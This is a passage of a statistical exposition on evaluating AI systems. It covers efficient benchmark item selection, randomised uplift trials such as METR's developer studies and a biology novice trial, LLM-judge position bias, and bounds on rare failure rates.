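Neither method gives every item a known chance of selection. Under Hofmann and colleagues' rule, the answers so far completely determine the next item. The evaluator therefore has to rely on the statistical model for the items that the system never gets.

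### What the new system has to share with the old ones

The statistical model can be trusted only if new systems succeed and fail in the same pattern as old ones. Suppose a group of 1,000 items contains 500 questions about computer code and 500 about law. Earlier systems did equally well on both, and their results gave no reason to separate the two subjects. The items chosen to represent the group all happen to be about code. A developer then trains a new system heavily on code, and it passes 80% of the code questions and 40% of the law questions. Its true score on the group is 60%, but the short test gives about 80%. Adding more code questions would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 80%. Similarly, an evaluator who fits a straight line to a curve using measurements from only its two ends can't correct the error by taking more measurements there. If the items were drawn at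 random from the whole group, the estimate would be 60% on average.

The pattern will probably persist, because AI systems often share designs and training data, and developers train some systems to imitate others. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 systems to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They repeatedly held out ten systems at random and fitted an item response theory model with several abilities to the rest. After seeing a held-out system's answers to 16 selected items, the model predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 points. Without a model, a random sample from the tested tasks could not have predicted these scores, because the system had answered no items from the other 112 tasks.

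The held-out systems were chosen at random from the same collection, whereas an evaluator usually wants to test a system that is newer than the ones in the records, and often better. Hofmann and colleagues describe how their method could fail in that case. If no earlier system passed a set of items, the model gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger system would soon reach those items, and the model could not rank them by difficulty. The researchers recommend refitting the model regularly with new results.

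### Why ranking is easier than scoring

Finding out which of two systems is better is often easier than estimating what each would score on the full benchmark, because some sampling errors affect both systems in the same way. If a random sample contains too many easy items, it raises both scores, and much of the error cancels out in the difference between them.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, express this using $\rho$, the average correlation between two systems' results across items. Suppose 200 systems are given the same 200 items, drawn at random from a benchmark of 10,000. Each system would pass half of the full benchmark, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the average of all 200 scores still has a standard error of about 2.5 points because the systems share much of the error. Adding more systems would barely reduce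 this, since they would all be given the same items, which may be easier or harder than the full benchmark.

For the difference between two systems, the standard error is

$$3.5 \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

If each system were given its own random draw of items, the figure would be 5.0 points. An evaluator who wants a ranking can therefore gain a good deal by drawing one random set of items and using it for every system.

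A selection can also rank systems well but give poor estimates of their scores on the full benchmark. For example, a test made only of hard items may separate the strongest systems very well, but their raw scores on it will be far below their full-benchmark scores.

### Selected items for ranking systems

Hofmann and colleagues fitted their method to 102 models, then tested it on copies of six other language models saved at different points in training. They ranked the copies using a few items from one benchmark and compared this ranking with the copies' ranking on another benchmark meant to measure the same capability. The table gives the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

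| Items | Random items, share correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptively chosen items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The adaptive method is better at every size, but more than half of its advantage comes from how it scores the answers. An evaluator could draw the items at random and use the statistical model to estimate ability. This would keep most of the gain with 100 items and nearly all of it with 500.

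Choosing the items adaptively had a larger effect on how much a model's measured progress fluctuated from one saved copy to the next. With 100 items, the index of this fluctuation was 19.8 for the share of random items answered correctly, 17.8 for ability estimated from random items, and 6.1 for the adaptive method. Lower fluctuation helps a developer tell whether training is still improving the model.

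The adaptive tests also contained far fewer items with wrong answer keys, about 0.01 per 100 items compared with 0.75 in random draws, because such items tend to have low discrimination. Leaving these items out clearly helps if the estimand is capability, but it can bias the result if the estimand is the score on the benchmark as published, which includes them.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the method to tasks such as translation and summarising, where answers get a score on a continuous scale. They held out four systems at a time from a set of 21 and ranked them using about 20 items per system, or 2% of the full test. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of systems in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, averaged 0.75 for adaptive selection, 0.71 for a fixed set of discriminating items and 0.62 for random sampling.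 Ignoring ties, that is about 88%, 86% and 81% of pairs in the right order.

The fixed set was best in four of the nine comparisons, adaptive selection in four and random sampling in one. The random baseline could have been stronger, though, because each system got its own random draw of items, while all the systems took the same fixed set. Part of the fixed set's advantage may have come from sharing the items rather than from how Balkır and colleagues chose them.

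Balkır and colleagues also used the model to report when a ranking was too close to call. It labelled about half of all pairs of systems as ties, whereas the full evaluation could not separate 26%. Of the pairs it ordered with confidence, 99% were right. Fitting the model requires running the earlier systems on the whole benchmark, and they estimate that the savings make up for this extra work after about 70 further evaluations.

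In a harder test, they fitted the model to systems from three developers and used it to rank three systems from other developers. Average $\tau$ was 0.76 for adaptive selection, 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random sampling. The fixed set ranked the three systems correctly in five of the nine comparisons. In two others, both on a question-answering benchmark called TruthfulQA, it put them in roughly reverse order, and an evaluator could not have detected this from its results. Adaptive selection had $\tau$ values of 0.57 and 0.87 in those two comparisons.

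Three systems make only three pairs, so reversing one pair changes $\tau$ by two-thirds. On one of the two TruthfulQA measures, the systems in the study scored within 0.7% of each other, so their true order is close to arbitrary. The test shows how a fixed selection can fail without warning, but it is too small to estimate how often that happens.

*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses several hundred systems to measure how far apart two of them must be before a short test ranks the better one first at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method of choosing them met this threshold for systems 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. For systems 2 points apart, no method ranked the better one first more than 65% of the time.

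Selecting items helped at these very small sizes. A method called Anchor Points, which groups items by how confident earlier systems were in their answers, did best, and tinyBenchmarks came second. But an evaluator often needs about 250 items to tell similar systems apart, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the selection methods. With 500 items, random sampling correctly ranked systems that were 2 points apart more than 90% of the time.

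These comparisons are relatively favourable to the selection methods, because Yauney and colleagues divided the systems at random into fitting and testing groups. Even so, careful selection helps only within a fairly narrow range. Ten or 25 items are enough to tell a strong system from a weak one, but developers more often compare systems that are nearly equal. Among systems of about eight billion parameters, a 25-item test from MMLU-Pro was too unreliable to compare 51% of the pairs.

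### Selected items for estimating a score

Averaging results on randomly drawn items is a stronger baseline for estimating scores than the claims for curated sets suggest. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found it hard to beat a random sample combined with a regression that predicts the missing results from the observed ones. As in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, much of the benefit of a statistical model was available without using it to choose the items.

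The more serious problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to weaker systems and tested them on stronger ones. Accuracy fell markedly, and few methods were more accurate than the plain average of a random sample. They conclude that prediction fails at the frontier, where evaluators need it most because nobody yet knows what a new system can do.

Zhang and colleagues found that one method kept a consistent but modest advantage over the plain average of a random sample, even for stronger systems. This method adds a correction for the model's errors on the sampled items, much as the prediction-corrected estimator does.

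Ling, Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 70 benchmarks. They tested several kinds of change between the systems used for fitting and the systems under test. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Weaker to stronger systems | New families of systems | Older to newer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
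| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 7.26 | 8.23 |
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

Every method that learned from past results did worse than random sampling, except BestRand, which the paper itself proposes. The changes in the systems can't fully explain this, because tinyBenchmarks was already slightly worse than random sampling in the paper's main comparison, which did not deliberately change the systems. Its average error on text benchmarks was 3.65 points, compared with 3.47 for random items. That comparison gave each method the results of only five earlier systems. Methods of this kind improve when they have results from hundreds or thousands of systems, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the original claims for tinyBenchmarks.

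BestRand is close to random sampling. To choose 200 items, the evaluator draws a pool of 800 at random and runs five cheap "probe" systems on it. A computer then draws 128 random sets of 200 from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool. The evaluator gives that set to all the systems under test. On text benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 3.47 to 2.92 points, about as much as using 40% more random items would.

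This is the same idea as redrawing a treatment assignment until the groups are balanced, with the probe results as the covariates. The 128 draws are slightly more than the limit of 100 that Banerjee and colleagues recommend for experiments. The search also makes the selection probabilities slightly unequal, because sets containing many items with unusual probe results are less likely to be chosen. An evaluator who wanted to weight the results would have to estimate those probabilities by repeating the search many times.

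### Letting the model guide a lottery

An evaluator can use past results and still avoid relying on the new system to follow them. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items, of which the budget covers 200, and a system that fails half. The share of failures among 200 random items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

Now suppose a model gives half the items a 10% chance of failure and the other half a 90% chance, and that these predictions are right. The variance left over in each item is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. An evaluator who averages the predictions and then corrects them using the errors on the 200 random items has a standard error of

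$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{200}} = 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

It would take about 560 random items to get the same precision without the predictions.

The next system does better than the model predicts. It fails none of the first half of the items and 80% of the second half, so its true failure rate is 40%. The average prediction is still 50%, so an evaluator who reports it is off by 10 points. Re-estimating the system's ability from its answers might reduce this error, but only as far as the model's fixed pattern of item difficulties allows. The corrected estimate doesn't require re-estimating ability. On average, the failure rate on the sampled items is 10 points lower than predicted, and subtracting this difference from 50% gives 40%, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

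Bad predictions can still make the corrected estimate less precise. If a third system fails half the items in each group, the average prediction happens to be right, but the predictions for individual items are useless. The corrected estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 if the evaluator had ignored the model.

Wu and colleagues combine this correction with adaptive selection. They fit a *factor model* to a table showing which earlier systems passed which items. The table may have many gaps. The model describes each system by a short list of numbers $u$, roughly its skills, and each item by another list $v_j$, roughly the skills it needs. The predicted chance of a pass depends on $u^\top v_j$, the sum of the products of the matching entries of the two lists.

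The evaluator keeps the item numbers fixed and starts a new system with the average skills of the old ones. Before each test, the model produces a predicted chance of failure $m_{t,j}$ for every item and a score $h_t(j)$ for how useful that item would be, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. Early on, $h_t$ favours items that will quickly reveal the new system's skills. Later it favours items whose results are hard to predict. The evaluator then draws the next item with probability

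$$q_t(j) = \frac{\tau}{N} + (1-\tau)\,h_t(j), \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

The first term spreads a small share $\tau$ of the probability equally over all the items, so no item's chance of selection can fall to zero, even when the model gives one result a probability near 1. Wu and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ to 5%. The computer records the selection chance at each draw.

Let $y_j$ be 1 if the system fails item $j$ and 0 if it passes. If draw $t$ picks item $j$, it gives the estimate

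$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{t,i} + \frac{y_j - m_{t,j}}{N\,q_t(j)}.$$

The evaluator updates the new system's skills, repeats the process until the budget runs out, and reports the average of all the $\phi_t$.

Earlier results influence both the predictions and the probabilities, but this causes no bias because both are fixed before the next draw. Each $\phi_t$ is a prediction-corrected estimate from a single draw, so its expected value is the system's failure rate on the benchmark, however wrong the factor model is. The same is true of the average of all the $\phi_t$. Unlike Aronow and colleagues, the evaluator doesn't need to split the data, because each prediction uses only earlier answers.

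Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 systems from a public leaderboard, using the older half as historical data and the newer half to evaluate the method. When the records for the older systems were complete, the method was as precise as a random sample four to five times the size. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 items chosen by the method gave the same precision as about 7,500 chosen at random. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, regardless of how recent or accurate the system was.

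Simpler designs that also chose items with known probabilities achieved part of this gain in efficiency. The best of them was about twice as efficient as plain random sampling and needed at most the average past result on each item, with no model of skills or adaptive updating.

The choice of systems may explain much of the difference between the fourfold to fivefold gain and the modest gains that Zhang and colleagues found. Krumdick and colleagues point out that the same leaderboard consists mostly of systems adapted from a small set of originals, so its newer entries probably resemble its older ones. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately tested stronger systems than those they had used for fitting.

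The gain also depends on the past results available. With only 0.1% of them, the method slightly outperformed the best simpler designs at most budgets, but not at the two largest. On a benchmark with no history, where Wu and colleagues had to carry information over from MMLU-Pro, using the method was equivalent to randomly sampling at most 1.32 times as many items. An evaluator with no useful information can set every prediction to the same value and every probability to $1/N$, which makes the method ordinary random sampling.

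Adaptive selection can do worse than drawing every item with equal probability, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in some of their experiments in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They study intervals that an evaluator can check after every answer, stopping once they are narrow enough. The intervals narrow slowly when predictions are inaccurate or when the selection probabilities are concentrated on too few items.

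Concentrated probabilities are risky because the estimator divides by $q_t(j)$. With $\tau$ at 5%, an item at the lowest possible probability gets up to 20 times the weight it would have in an equal-chance draw. If the model predicts with near certainty that the system will pass such an item and it fails, that one result can move an estimate based on 200 draws by nearly 10 points. Such surprises should be rare if the model is good, but a new kind of system may produce more of them. Raising $\tau$ to 20% limits the effect to 2.5 points, but uses more of the draws on items the model already predicts well.

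## Randomly assigning people, prompts and judges in studies of AI

A *human uplift study* measures how much an AI system helps the people who use it, which a benchmark score does not show. The study compares people working with the system to people working without it, because no one can do the same task for the first time under both conditions. Researchers usually decide at random who gets the AI, or which tasks each person may use it for.

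### Forecasts with the wrong sign

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran one of these trials in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers listed real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

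| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The experts' forecasts were wrong about the direction of the effect, and so were the programmers' own estimates after they had done the work. In a later update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. This excludes all the forecasts, but it is only moderate evidence that AI slowed people down. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, and Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims from such trials.

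The programmers' forecasts were quite good in another respect. They had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so the programmers knew which tasks were long, even though they were wrong about AI. This mattered because the coin had given the AI condition slightly harder tasks. The average time was 34% higher with AI, and Becker and colleagues reached the figure of 19% by adjusting for the forecasts:

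$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\, A_i + \delta \log \hat T_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI, and $\hat T_i$ is the forecast time without AI. Pairing tasks with similar forecasts before tossing the coin would have removed most of that imbalance.

The trial is therefore good evidence against relying on informed opinion about an effect, but weaker evidence against Kasy's argument. A fixed assignment that balanced the forecast times would probably have exposed the same mistake, because balancing them doesn't depend on whether anyone expects AI to help. Either way, the evaluator has to stop the programmers from choosing when to use AI, because they would use it for the tasks that suit it.

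Taking logarithms also affects what the trial measures. It reduces the influence of a few very long tasks, but an employer who pays by the hour has to pay for those too. Deaton raises this problem in *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (2019), using an American health insurance experiment in which one participant had an extremely expensive pregnancy. The result can depend on which group such an outlier is assigned to. Using logarithms can make the estimate more stable, but an insurer still has to pay the full dollar cost. In the METR trial, however, the plain ratio of average times also showed a slowdown.

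### A trial with nine successes

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. An independent statistician assigned the groups using random numbers from a public source, having registered in advance which numbers to use. Sceptics can therefore check that nobody redrew the groups to get a preferred result.

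The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both rates were far too high, but their ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval. The results therefore show that the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, but not that they were wrong about the effect of AI, as the forecasters in the developer trial were. Hong and colleagues had planned the sample size around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial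 had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial to get more from the data. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it (interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate still uses the randomly assigned groups, but it also relies on a model of how the tasks are related.

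The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without ($p = 0.059$). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% ($p = 0.025$). The second comparison has a smaller p-value, but it leaves out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other. Random assignment made the groups comparable on average when the trial began, but it can't ensure that the people who stayed were comparable, even when similar numbers left.

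### People who refuse, drop out or change tools

METR began a second developer trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 it had decided that the results were unreliable. The estimated change in time taken was −18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%).

More programmers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

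Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on seven tasks in ten and by 60% on the other three, and that all the tasks take equally long without it. The average saving is 25%. If programmers hold back all the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial's estimate will be about 10%, however many tasks it includes, because random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks they submit.

Dropping tasks after the toss is worse, because it makes the two conditions differ. Suppose AI makes no difference and each condition has 40 one-hour tasks and ten six-hour tasks, so the average is two hours in both. If programmers abandon five of the long tasks when they can't use AI, that condition's average falls to 1.56 hours, and AI seems to make work take 29% longer. In the first trial, programmers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything showed a similar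 slowdown. In the second, one programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

METR is considering several other designs. It could assign each programmer to use AI on every task or on none, which would make it less tempting to hold back tasks. But more people might then refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. It could also give everyone the same task, which would prevent programmers from selecting tasks that suit them, though the researcher might choose one that AI is well suited to. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) used this design, with programmers building a web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Becker and colleagues cite the trial's 56% speedup but object that the task was very basic, unlike most programming, and probably close to examples in the AI's training data.

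METR still thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, and bases this mostly on what participants told it. This fits Deaton's general criticism of randomised trials. He thinks they are useful but objects to ranking them above all other evidence, even when many people drop out or refuse their assignment.

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues report interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One expert noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests while the team was designing its study. If participants start at different times, such a change gives them different treatments. In the biology trial, everyone started together, and the AI group gained two new models in the last few weeks. The comparison was still fair, but it measured the effect of a changing set of tools. The experts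 recommend keeping the same version available throughout a study, which usually requires the AI company's cooperation.

People in the control group can also get the treatment on their own. One expert pointed out that patients in a drug trial probably can't obtain the drug unless the researchers give it to them, but anyone can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, and four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI later reported using it anyway. The experts also suggested letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

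Even a perfect trial may not answer a decision maker's question. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed aimed partly to assess misuse by attackers, who can't be recruited, so researchers have to study students or professionals instead. One expert distinguished between how well people use AI for a task now, which a trial with today's novices measures, and how well they will use it after a few years of practice, which safety decisions often depend on.

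Deaton argues that whether a result applies elsewhere depends on where someone wants to use it, and is not a property of the study. He suggests randomising within subgroups that might respond differently, then reweighting their results to match the new population. This can correct for a different mix of beginners and experts, but it can't show how a group absent from the trial would have responded.

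### Randomising whether a judge sees a recommendation

Sometimes a person makes the final decision and an AI system only advises. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, study a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people had to deposit bail. The judge saw a computed risk score with a recommendation in some cases but not in others.

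The judge can err by releasing someone without bail who goes on to commit a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one. Nobody can observe the second error, because it depends on what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can still measure how the recommendation changes the rate of this error.

Let $h$ be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. In group $z$, let $c_z$ be the share whom the judge correctly releases and $u_z$ the share from whom the judge demands bail unnecessarily, with $z=1$ if the judge sees the score. Random assignment makes $h$ the same in both groups on average, so

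$$c_1 + u_1 = h = c_0 + u_0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u_1 - u_0 = c_0 - c_1.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 commit a crime and 560 don't. With it, the judge releases 650, of whom 120 commit a crime and 530 don't. The score has prevented 20 wrong releases but added 30 unnecessary demands for bail. Nobody knows the total number of unnecessary demands in either group, only the difference. The score has made the judge's decisions slightly worse if both errors count equally, but better if an unnecessary demand counts half as much as a wrong release.

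This calculation doesn't require a model of how the judge decides, but it assumes that the score affects the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision and that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. In the interim data on 1,891 cases, showing the score made no significant difference to either error rate.

The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only put limits on how well such decisions would have worked, because they don't know what would have happened if defendants had been released when the score recommended release but the judge demanded bail. The limits still show that using the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge's decisions were clearly better overall only if an unnecessary demand for bail counts at least 1.78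 times as much as a wrong release.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the assumption that cases don't affect each other. A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that appears in only half of the cases. Suppose the judge starts following it only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it half the time will then find no effect, although showing it every time would change many decisions. They offer this as a model of behaviour and don't demonstrate that it happened in the Dane County trial. Researchers could test it by showing the score to different judges at different, randomly chosen rates, but the Dane County trial had only one judge.

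Raji and Liu also report that the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. This alternating rule has the same weakness as the one in the example of the faster server.

### Answer order and prompt wording

The results of automated tests also depend on conditions that nobody wants to measure, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, and which of two answers an AI judge reads first.

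Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but an AI judge picks the first answer it sees 56% of the time. An evaluator who always puts A first will report that A wins about 56% of the time, whether the test has 200 questions or 200,000. Tossing one coin to choose the order for the whole test makes A's expected win rate 50%, but the win rate in any one test will still be about 6 points too high or too low.

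Tossing a coin for each question works much better. With 200 questions, an uneven split between the two orders typically shifts A's win rate by $6/\sqrt{200} = 0.42$ points, which is small beside the standard error of 3.5 points from having only 200 verdicts. Running both orders on every question removes the imbalance. A's expected win rate is 56% when it comes first and 44% when it comes second, so the average is exactly 50%.

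This cancellation depends on both systems gaining equally from coming first. If A gains 6 points and B gains 10, the average over the two orders is

$$\tfrac12\big[(50+6) + (50-10)\big] = 48\%.$$

A random order has the same error of 2 points on average, so randomising doesn't solve this problem either.

An alternative is to put A first on exactly half of the questions. The bias then cancels exactly only if it is equally strong on both halves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that the bias is most pronounced when the two answers are close in quality, so it varies between questions. Running both orders on each question avoids this problem but doubles the number of verdicts. If the order rarely changes a verdict, the second run adds little, and 200 verdicts give a standard error of about 5 points when spread over 100 questions in both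 orders, compared with 3.5 points over 200 questions in one order each.

The 6 points in the example are well within the range researchers have found. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a gap of 12.5 points.

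The direction of a judge's position bias can also change between tests. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different set of comparisons, the same model chose the same position in both orders on 300 pairs, and on 273 of those it chose the second answer. An evaluator therefore can't safely measure a judge's bias on one test and subtract it on another. Balancing the order of the answers works even if the evaluator doesn't know the direction or size of the bias.

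A judge can also have little bias on average but still be unreliable on individual questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when two answers swapped places, the verdict failed to reverse on 25% of pairs for the most consistent of three judges and 76% for the least consistent. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when judges scored answers against a list of criteria, changing the order of the criteria changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. The judge with the least average bias was little better than the others. A random order is adequate for estimating an average win rate over many questions, but a developer who uses each verdict to pick an answer needs to run several orders on that question.

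Running every order soon becomes impractical. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge ranks five answers at once, which allows 120 orders, so the researchers draw a new random order for each call. An answer's chance of being ranked first varied by position from 17.9% to 22.4%, when it should have been 20%. They could have balanced position with only five orders by rotating the answers so that each appears once in every position. Rotation wouldn't balance which answer comes immediately before which, so choosing the starting order at random would still be sensible.

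It is better to balance known conditions that have only a few values, such as the order of two answers, than to randomise them. Prompt wording has too many possibilities to balance in this way. The review of reward modelling describes maths problems where words such as "more" or "less" pushed models towards the answer that matched the word, even when the questions were logically equivalent.

Suppose different wordings of the instructions change a system's score with a standard deviation of 4 points. An evaluator who picks one wording at random for the whole benchmark has a typical error of 4 points from the wording alone, however many items there are. Drawing ten wordings and giving each to a random tenth of the items reduces that error to $4/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.3$ points. The result estimates the average score over the list of wordings the evaluator drew from. If the evaluator wrote that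 list, its wordings may not resemble the way users phrase their requests.

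## Rare failures and developers who prepare for the test

When failures are rare, plain random sampling spends almost the whole budget on answers that are fine. Suppose a system handles millions of requests and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. An evaluator who grades 1,000 random requests will find no failure at all with probability

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%.$$

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 may matter a great deal. At ten million requests a day, it means 1,000 failures, some of which might be instructions for making a weapon.

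### What a clean sample shows

A sample without failures does put a limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $F$, then $n$ random draws are all clean with probability $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. With 1,000 clean requests the bound is 0.3%, thirty times the true rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean requests, and a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would handle that many without a failure only 5% of the time.

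A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on $F$ gives almost exactly the same 0.3% bound. A much tighter bound after 1,000 requests without a failure must come from the prior.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to the lists of harmful prompts that researchers use to check whether a system refuses. Finding no failures on 520 prompts bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, and the largest suite it reviews, with 2,100 prompts, could lower this to 0.14%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts will find no failures 73% of the time. These figures treat the prompts as roughly independent trials. If researchers wrote the prompts, the bound applies at best to the kind of prompt they tend to write, and not to what users will ask.

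### Sampling where failures are likely

Evaluators often have some idea of where the failures are. Suppose an evaluator correctly suspects a group that makes up 1% of requests, perhaps those that mention chemicals. Requests in this group fail 1% of the time and the others never fail, so the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. The evaluator draws 500 requests at random from the suspect group and 500 from the rest.

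About five of the suspect requests will fail, and the chance of finding none is under 1%. With five failures, the estimate for the whole stream is

$$0.01 \times \frac{5}{500} = 1 \text{ in } 10{,}000,$$

with a standard error of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{500}} = 0.4 \text{ in } 10{,}000.$$

A plain random sample would need about 50,000 requests for the same precision. But this design leaves only 500 requests for everything outside the suspect group, so the bound on the failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. An evaluator who worries about this could draw 200 requests from the suspect group and 800 from the rest. The standard error would then be 0.7 in 10,000 and the bound just under 0.4%.

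In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found even more concentrated failures. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model, came from versions in which two sevenths of the balls were blue. Their method first samples every version with equal probability, then makes the values found among the failures more likely and repeats. It then weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than equal-probability sampling for the same precision.

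Kim and colleagues' method, like Wu and colleagues' method for benchmarks, still draws partly from the original distribution, so that no single failure gets an enormous weight. But the method has to find a few failures by chance before it can learn from them. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem where they saw too few failures, and the error rates they report are mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, well above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in the title. They also knew the probability of every version of a problem because they had generated the problems themselves. Evaluators seldom know this about real requests, though they can still sort a log of requests into groups and count them.

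Looking for failures and estimating how common they are can call for different designs. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on models that write code, found that methods aimed at failures exposed them sooner, while statistical sampling gave the most reliable estimates of accuracy. An evaluator can do some of both by drawing test cases with known, unequal probabilities.

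### If the suspicion is wrong

Now suppose that the suspect group never fails, and that the 1 in 10,000 comes from requests nobody suspected. The 500 clean suspect requests show that the group contributes at most 0.6 failures per 10,000, so the evaluator does learn that the suspicion was mistaken or exaggerated. The other 500 draws will probably not reveal where the failures are:

| Failure rate outside the suspect group | Chance that 500 random draws find a failure | Chance with 1,000 |
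|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% |

The random half protects well against a large mistake, such as overlooking a kind of request that always fails and makes up 1% of all requests. It is nearly useless against a small mistake, but so is using the whole budget for random draws.

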